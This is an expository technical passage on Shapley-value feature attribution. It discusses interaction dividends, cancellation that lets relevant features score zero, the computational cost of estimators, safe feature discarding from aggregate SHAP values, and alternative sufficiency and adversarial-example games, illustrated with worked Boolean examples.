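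Two networks with similar accuracy usually had quite different sets of confusing samples, but the sets became similar when the networks shared the parameters of their first layer, even if they were trained on different images. Zhang and colleagues' experiments show that offsetting terms and overfitting occur together, which is weaker than their conclusion that offsetting terms explain overfitting. They also identified confusing samples using only the average order of the terms, reasoning that high-order terms without offsetting are rare in practice.

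None of these measurements shows that an individual feature's score hides a large effect, because the sums run over all sets, not just those that contain that feature. The model x₁x₂ − x₃x₄ has a positive and a negative strength of 1 at order 2, if each product counts as one AND. Yet each feature has only one dividend, so nothing cancels in any feature's score. Even offsetting terms within a single feature's score would not prove that it hides a large effect, as the OR models show. The researchers could get closer to an answer by using the masked outputs they already have to compute each patch's mean absolute contribution and compare it with the patch's score.

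Another measurement avoids cancellation between terms by discarding signs. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) remove two parts of an input, separately and together, while keeping the rest, and measure the length of the resulting interaction vector. In the language models GPT-2 and BERT, nearby words interacted more strongly than distant ones. In three-bit parity, the same comparison gives an interaction of size 2 for each pair, whereas the averaged index gives 0. But this measurement covers only one coalition of the other features, and without a sign it cannot distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that are redundant.

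### What a breakdown costs

Computing every dividend requires the model's output for all 2^n coalitions of n features. Ten features require 1,024 outputs, which explains the use of ten image patches. Twenty-five require about 34 million, and Thies and colleagues stop exhaustive calculation at that number of features. Listing only low-order interactions makes the table smaller, but 100 features still form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

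Averages by coalition size take the least computation of any breakdown. A program that estimates Shapley values from random orders already tracks how many features came before each one, so it can group the contributions by that number. With ten features and 1,000 random orders, each feature gets about 100 contributions for each size. This would be enough to detect parity, but not the switch.

For larger sets, most methods assume sparsity, meaning that only a few terms matter. The Shanghai group has proved that the number of sizeable terms grows only as a power of n in networks whose outputs vary smoothly as features are masked. Cheng and colleagues put that power between 1.5 and 2, and Zhang and colleagues between 0.9 and 1.2. But a model can be sparse in one kind of term and not in another. Ten-bit parity has 1,023 dividends and only one Fourier term besides the constant, while an AND of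 ten features has one dividend and needs all 1,024 Fourier terms.

Decision trees are an exception because their structure makes exact calculation fast. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Computing the table of pairs takes longer by a factor proportional to the number of features.

Thies and colleagues use this speed for other models too. Their method, ProxySHAP, has three steps:

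1. Run the model on a random sample of coalitions.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the model's output from the list of features that are on.
3. Calculate the interactions of the trees exactly, and if the sample is large enough, use the trees' remaining errors to correct them.

On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP was generally more accurate than earlier methods for estimating interactions, often by several orders of magnitude, and it handled more than 1,000 features. The correction in its last step makes the estimates exact once the sample includes every coalition, but it adds noise. For Shapley interactions up to order k among n features, the bound on the correction's variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of coalitions in the sample. For triples among 100 features, the sample would need many more than 10,000 coalitions to keep this bound small. Thies and colleagues recommend the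 correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 features.

Without the correction, the result is only as accurate as the trees, and cancellation is hard for trees to learn. A tree splits on one feature at a time. In parity with an even number of features, the average output is the same whether a given feature is on or off, so no first split improves the fit. The tests include a wide range of real models but do not examine games like this one separately.

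For molecules and other graphs, Heidari and Rabusseau train a compact substitute model whose structure follows the graph. They evaluate each feature's curve on the substitute at n or more values of t and solve for the coefficients, which are the order totals. With as few as 50 runs of the original model, their Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones. The method assumes that most interactions are between nearby parts of the graph.

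Some of the best new estimators for the Shapley value don't help break it down by interaction order. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, fits only the odd part of the game and had the best average rank among eleven estimators in their tests. Ignoring the even part is sensible when estimating the Shapley value, because the even part never affects it. But exclusive-or is entirely even apart from its constant, so the fitted model would not capture it. The sampled outputs would still contain it, so they are worth keeping for an analyst who wants to look for cancellation.

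Estimating high-order dividends also requires precise values of v. A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2^k of these values, so if each had an independent error of typical size ε, the dividend's error would be about 2^(k/2) times ε, or 32ε for ten features. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, a continuous version of parity with a single high-order interaction. With too few background samples, the estimates contained lower-order interactions that did not exist. For a three-way checkerboard, these disappeared as the sample grew. For a seven-way checkerboard, Bordt and von Luxburg could detect the interaction reliably but could not estimate it precisely with a reasonable number of samples.

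A common shortcut is to calculate interactions only among the features that look important. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for their two text models, using Integrated Gradients to choose the features. The shortcut saves much computation, but it can discard the features whose effects cancel. Integrated Gradients gives both features of an exclusive-or a score of zero at (1, 1), so the shortcut would drop both and never calculate the −2 interaction between them.

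## What a zero or near-zero score allows one to conclude

Anyone who drops a feature because its score is near zero assumes that the feature does not matter. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, test this assumption against a definition of "matter" from logic instead of game theory.

### Relevant features that score zero

Huang and Marques-Silva call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their input values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

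Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, show how to check this with a decision tree that has four binary features, all of them 0 at the input. Fixing features 2 and 3 leaves four possible inputs, and the tree gives one of them a different prediction, so the pair is insufficient. Fixing feature 4 as well leaves two inputs, both with the original prediction. Features 2, 3 and 4 form the only minimal sufficient set, so feature 1 is irrelevant.

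The switch model outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1), it has two minimal sufficient sets. Fixing x₁ and x₂ guarantees an output of 1, and so does fixing x₂ and x₃, because both possible outputs are then 1. All three features are therefore relevant. If every combination of values is equally likely in the background data, x₁ still has a Shapley value of zero.

Conversely, at (1, 0, 1), an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score. The output is 0 and the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁, x₂}, so x₃ is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8.

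As noted earlier, changing x₁ alone would not change the switch model's output at (1, 1, 1). Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, give a more troubling example with just two binary features. One version of it is this:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), setting x₁ to 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is sufficient by itself and x₂ is irrelevant. With uniform background data again, the average output is 0.75 with both features off, 1 with only x₁ on, 1.25 with only x₂ on, and 1 with both on. Switching on x₁ therefore adds 0.25 when x₂ is off and subtracts 0.25 when x₂ is on, so its Shapley value is zero. The full 0.25 difference between the prediction and the average goes to x₂.

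Here even the simplest counterfactual test contradicts the scores. Changing x₁ alone would raise the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing x₂ alone would leave it unchanged.

### Counting the zeros

To find out how common the problem is, Huang and Marques-Silva calculated exact Shapley values for all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables at all 16 inputs, using uniform background data.

| What happens at one or more inputs | Functions | Share |
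|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 65,320 | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 40,448 | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not, at the same input | 2,592 | 3.96% |

A function counts towards these totals if at least one of its 16 inputs shows the problem, which makes the shares look high. The enumeration found a relevant feature with a score of zero in 43,008 of the 1,048,576 combinations of a function and an input, or about 4%.

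Of the 65,280 functions of four variables that use a given feature, 1,346 (2.1%) give it a score of exactly zero at a given input. The score is half of a weighted average of the feature's effect over the eight settings of the other three features. The setting in the input itself has a weight of 45/96, each setting that differs from it in one feature has 11/96, each that differs in two has 5/96, and the one that differs in all three has 3/96. The effects are +1, −1 or 0, and few combinations of them add up to zero with these weights.

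In all but two of those 1,346 functions, the zero correctly indicates that changing the feature alone would leave the output at that input unchanged. A zero does not reliably indicate this for models with other outputs, as the two-feature example above shows, or for scores that use a single baseline, where exclusive-or gives a zero to features that do change the output.

These counts give every function equal weight, and most Boolean functions don't resemble trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with 6 to 10 binary features and checked all 3,200 possible inputs. No relevant feature scored zero, but irrelevant features outranked relevant ones at 3% of the inputs for one tree and at up to 59% for another. The absence of exact zeros is only mildly reassuring, because a small irregularity in a learned tree can turn an exact zero into a score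 of 0.01, which most readers would treat as zero.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, proves that relevant features can score zero in models with any odd number of features from three up. The proof takes any non-constant Boolean function, copies it onto a second set of features, and adds a selector feature that decides which copy determines the output. At an input where the two sets have the same values and the output is 1, the selector is relevant but scores zero. The switch is the smallest of these models, and in all of them this score is zero under every semivalue.

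The construction works for large models but does not show that such models are common. For n features, it guarantees at least 2^(2^((n−1)/2)) − 2 functions with this problem, which for five features is 14 out of about 4.3 billion. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds fairly loose, and the true number is probably much higher.

There is even less evidence from applications. Raskutti and colleagues found no evidence that cancellation is common with causal Shapley values, but they also know of no general condition that rules it out. A zero score therefore cannot establish that a feature is irrelevant, even if cancellation is rare. The office-occupancy and bike-rental models show that cancellation can happen in models trained on real data, but those predictions were not a random sample, so they don't show how often it happens.

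### Whether a zero is an error

Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that Shapley values are inadequate for explaining predictions, but their argument depends on a premise about what the scores are for. They quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, according to which a feature with no influence gets a contribution of 0. This is the null-feature axiom. Its converse does not hold, since a feature with a contribution of 0 can still have influence.

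The other complaint, that irrelevant features get non-zero scores, is consistent with the axiom. The axiom applies only to features that are null in the averaged game, and an irrelevant feature need not be null there. In the switch model at (1, 0, 1), x₃ is irrelevant because fixing x₁ and x₂ determines the output. But when x₁ is unknown, learning that x₃ is 1 raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4. The score of 1/8 reflects that increase.

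Shapley values divide up the difference between a prediction and a reference, whereas relevance depends on whether fixing features guarantees the prediction. A relevant feature can therefore have a near-zero score without any cancellation. Consider an AND of 30 binary features at an input of all zeros. Fixing any one feature at 0 guarantees an output of 0, so every feature is relevant. But the output is 1 for only one of about a billion possible inputs, so with uniform background data the prediction is almost equal to the average. The 30 Shapley values add up to about minus one billionth, and their near-zero scores accurately reflect how little there is to allocate.

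This defence is weaker when applied to how people use the scores. Readers of a chart headed "feature importance" can easily take a short bar to mean that the feature hardly matters, which the Shapley formula does not justify. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé have since moved closer to this view. They now attribute the problem to the usual game, which averages the model's output, and apply the Shapley formula to a different game.

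Raskutti and colleagues note that a feature can be irrelevant in several senses: the model's output may never depend on it, the outcome may be statistically independent of it, or removing it may not make the best possible predictions worse. They ask which sense a method is meant to measure and whether a zero score establishes irrelevance in that sense. Leave-one-covariate-out importance compares the lowest achievable error with and without a feature, so by definition a zero means exactly that removing the feature does not raise that error for that class of models. A zero Shapley value of an averaged output does not establish irrelevance in any of these senses.

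The admissions rule from the section on exclusive-or, which admits only men in one department and rejects only men in the other, shows how much the senses can differ. If gender and department are independent and each department gets half of the applicants, the rule admits half of the men and half of the others. It therefore meets a common fairness standard called demographic parity, which Raskutti and colleagues classify as statistical independence between the decision and the protected attribute. Yet changing an applicant's gender would reverse the decision in either department. A zero score for gender in one department does not establish either that the rule meets demographic parity or that changing an applicant's gender would reverse the decision.

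### Zero at one input and zero at every input

A score of zero at one input is much weaker evidence than a score of zero at every input. For the switch model with uniform background data, this is easy to see if s₁, s₂ and s₃ stand for the three features, with the values −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1. The model is then

$$f=\tfrac12+\tfrac14 s_2+\tfrac14 s_3+\tfrac14 s_1s_2-\tfrac14 s_1s_3.$$

Each term after the first is the dividend of the features it contains. A dividend's sign can change from one input to another, but its absolute value stays the same. The Shapley value of x₁ is half the sum of the last two terms, or s₁(s₂ − s₃)/8. It is zero at four inputs and 1/4 or −1/4 at the other four, which matches the scores already reported. Its average absolute value over all eight inputs is 1/8, compared with 1/4 for each of the other two features.

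Every model with binary features has a formula of this kind, so with uniform background data, a feature that the model uses has non-zero dividends at every input. A score of zero therefore means either that the model ignores the feature everywhere or that the feature's dividends cancel at this input. Computing the score at other inputs can distinguish the two cases, because the signs of the dividends vary with the input and the dividends cannot cancel at every input.

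Many analysts already combine scores from different inputs by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset, and then discard the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists scientific studies that rank features by such averages, including some in *Science* and *Nature*. It shows that the practice can fail even when a feature's score is exactly zero at every input that can occur.

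In a counterexample by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the data lie on a ring in the plane, so each value of one feature allows only certain values of the other. The model's output on the ring depends on both features, but feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero all the way around. This happens because the SHAP calculation also uses hybrid inputs, many of which lie off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a linear program to choose outputs for the off-ring inputs that cancel feature 1's effect on the ring.

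Four points are enough to reproduce the problem by hand. Suppose that the data consist of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and that the model is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1\,(1-4x_2^2).$$

At all four points, the output equals x₁. Here is the game for the input (1, 0), with the four points as background data:

| Features on | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x₁ | −1 |
| x₂ | 0 |
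| both | 1 |

When only x₁ is on, the output is 1 in the half of the hybrids where x₂ is 0 and −3 in the half where x₂ is 1 or −1, so the average is −1. Switching on x₁ contributes −1 when x₂ is off and +1 when x₂ is on. These contributions cancel, so the score of x₁ is zero. At (−1, 0) the same happens with the signs reversed, and at the other two points every contribution of x₁ is zero.

So x₁ scores zero on all the data, even though it completely determines the output. At (1, 0), x₂ gets a score of 1. An analyst who kept x₂ and discarded x₁ could no longer distinguish (1, 0) from (−1, 0), although their outputs are 1 and −1.

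The problem disappears if the analyst also computes SHAP values at inputs that mix values from different data points. The extended support contains every combination of values that the features can take separately. In the four-point example, it has nine points, including (1, 1). Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature has a SHAP value of zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model ignores the feature there. Such a feature is safe to discard because the extended support includes the real data. In the example, x₁ has a SHAP value of −2 at (1, 1), which shows that the model uses it.

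### How small is small enough

Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so a practical rule needs a threshold. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide a bound for a model with n features and outputs between 0 and 1. They draw each feature independently from its own distribution, both for the background data and for the inputs to explain. If the average absolute SHAP value of a feature is at most ε, then some function that does not use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below n²ε. (They write d for the number of features.)

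Their proof uses linear operators, but functional ANOVA gives a shorter route to the same bound. When the features are independent, the dividends for different sets are uncorrelated across inputs. Let σ_S² be the average of d(S)² over all inputs, and let φ_i be feature i's Shapley value, which varies from input to input. Then

$$\text{average of }\varphi_i^2=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|^2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{S\ni i}\sigma_S^2.$$

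The last sum is the mean squared error of the best function without feature i, because that function keeps every dividend that does not involve i and omits the rest. The error is therefore at most n² times the average squared Shapley value. When outputs are between 0 and 1, a Shapley value is at most 1 in absolute value, so its square is no larger than its absolute value. Replacing the squares with absolute values bounds the error by n²ε.

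The bound is often too weak to be useful. A constant guess of 1/2 already has a squared error of at most 1/4 for any output between 0 and 1. The bound improves on this only if n²ε is below 1/4, so ε must be below 1/(4n²). With ten features, the average absolute score must be under 0.0025, and with 100 features, under 0.000025.

An analyst can get a better bound from the same SHAP values by averaging their squares. The table compares the two bounds with the true error for models whose inputs are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

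| Feature | Average absolute score | Bound from absolute scores | Bound from squared scores | True error without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature of exclusive-or | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| x₁ in the switch model | 1/8 | 9/8 | 9/32 | 1/8 |
| Any feature of ten-bit parity | 1/20 | 5 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Parity shows why the bound from squared scores needs the factor of n². In ten-bit parity, where the output is 0 or 1, each feature scores 1/20 or −1/20 at every input, yet no function of the other nine features predicts the output better than a constant guess. The scores are small because the difference of 1/2 between the output and its average is divided equally among the ten features.

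Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend randomly shuffling each feature's column of the data table separately, then using the shuffled table both as the background data and as the inputs to explain. This removes the dependence between features but keeps each feature's values. In the four-point example, both features are nonzero in a quarter of the shuffled inputs. The score of x₁ is 2 or −2 on those inputs and zero on the rest, so its average absolute score is about 1/2 instead of zero.

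They prove a similar bound for KernelSHAP estimates, with an extra term for sampling error. The result does not depend on how closely KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values, which is useful because the approximation can be poor. In Huang and Marques-Silva's tests on six datasets, the standard SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of 3,200 inputs.

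However, shuffling can create inputs that never occur in reality, and a feature may fail the test only because the model behaves oddly on them. The bound is also an average over shuffled inputs, so the error on real data can be larger. For example, if two features always agree and each has 100 equally common values, only 1% of the shuffled inputs can occur in reality. The average error on those inputs could be up to 100 times the average over all shuffled inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer the method as a repair for an already widespread practice, not as the best way to select features.

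### Scoring the variance instead of the output

A zero is also meaningful in the game mentioned earlier that scores accuracy instead of the output, because contributions cannot cancel in it. Apart from a constant, v(S) in that game is the variance that S explains, which is the variance across all inputs of the average output given the features in S. For exclusive-or with two independent fair bits, knowing one bit leaves the average output at 1/2, so each feature explains nothing alone. Together they explain the whole variance of 1/4, so each has a Shapley value of 1/8.

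When the features are independent, the dividends of this game are the variances σ_S² from the derivation above. None of them is negative, so they cannot cancel, and a score of zero means that the model's output does not depend on the feature, except perhaps on inputs with zero probability. A feature's Shapley value in this game is the sum of σ_S²/|S| over the sets S that contain the feature. It lies between the average squared SHAP value, which is the same sum with |S|² in place of |S|, and the error from discarding the feature, which is the sum of the undivided variances. For x₁ in the switch model, the average squared SHAP value is 1/32, the Shapley value is 1/16 and the error is 1/8. For each feature in ten-bit parity, they are 1/400, 1/40 and 1/4.

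Even here, a small score does not justify discarding the feature. In ten-bit parity, each feature accounts for only a tenth of the variance, but removing any one makes the other nine useless.

The variance game cannot explain an individual prediction or show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. When the features depend on one another, the game is still monotone if v uses averages conditioned on the known features, but redundancy can then produce negative dividends and dilute the scores.

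### Scoring guarantees

Researchers who criticized Shapley values for missing relevant features have also proposed games that do explain single predictions. In the game that Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé use, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so the game is monotone, and a feature with a Shapley or Banzhaf value of zero must be null. A feature is null in this game exactly when it is irrelevant, so a value of zero means that the feature is irrelevant at this input.

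This game treats all insufficient sets alike, even if one of them nearly guarantees the prediction. Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, refine it with adversarial examples. They list the minimal sets of features whose values, if changed together, can alter the prediction. Each set's weight is the number of adversarial examples it allows, meaning inputs that change the prediction by altering only the features in that set. Fixing any one feature in the set blocks all of those examples. A coalition's value is the total weight of the sets it blocks, divided by the number of sets.

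Adding a feature can only block more sets, so this game is monotone too. Any one member is enough to block a set, so each set behaves like an OR of its members. For a set with k members and weight w, the OR formulas give each member w/k towards its Shapley value and w/2^(k−1) towards its Banzhaf value, before dividing by the number of sets. Huang and colleagues prove that a relevant feature always has a positive score and an irrelevant one always scores zero. Positive and negative terms therefore cannot cancel to give a relevant feature a score of zero, although dilution can still make its score small.

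In the switch model at (1, 1, 1), the minimal sets of features that can alter the prediction are {x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Each allows one adversarial example. The table compares the resulting scores with the usual ones.

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, average output with uniform background data | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Shapley value, sufficiency game | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf value, sufficiency game | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
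| Shapley and Banzhaf values, adversarial-example game | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

x₁ now has a positive score in both of the new games. The scores show how much a feature helps to guarantee the prediction, or to block the smallest changes that would alter it. They do not show whether the feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much. For AND, OR and exclusive-or at the input (1, 1), both games give each feature 1/2, so a reader cannot tell the three models apart. The sufficiency game also gives 1/30 to each feature in the AND of 30 features at all zeros, where the prediction would be the same for nearly every other input.

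Huang and colleagues compared their scores with SHAP scores on a model that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend. For one person, the features "Married" and "Crime Against Person" had SHAP scores of almost zero but scores that were not very low in the adversarial-example game. This shows that the two methods can give different results on real data. The difference is not evidence of cancellation, because a feature can help guarantee a prediction and still have little effect on the average output.

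The number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. For classification trees, the calculation averaged less than a hundredth of a second per prediction. For boosted trees on a dataset of vehicles, it took about 493 seconds, even though Huang and colleagues estimated the weights by sampling, while SHAP took a thousandth of a second.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé reduce the computation needed for the sufficiency game by checking sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if no sampled input has the same values for those features and a different prediction. The researchers estimate the Shapley values from random orders of the features. With an exact check of sufficiency, irrelevant features always get an estimate of zero, but a relevant feature can too if no sampled order places it where it completes a sufficient set. When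 a table has many features and few rows, most sets of fixed values match no other row, so they count as sufficient without evidence that they guarantee the prediction.
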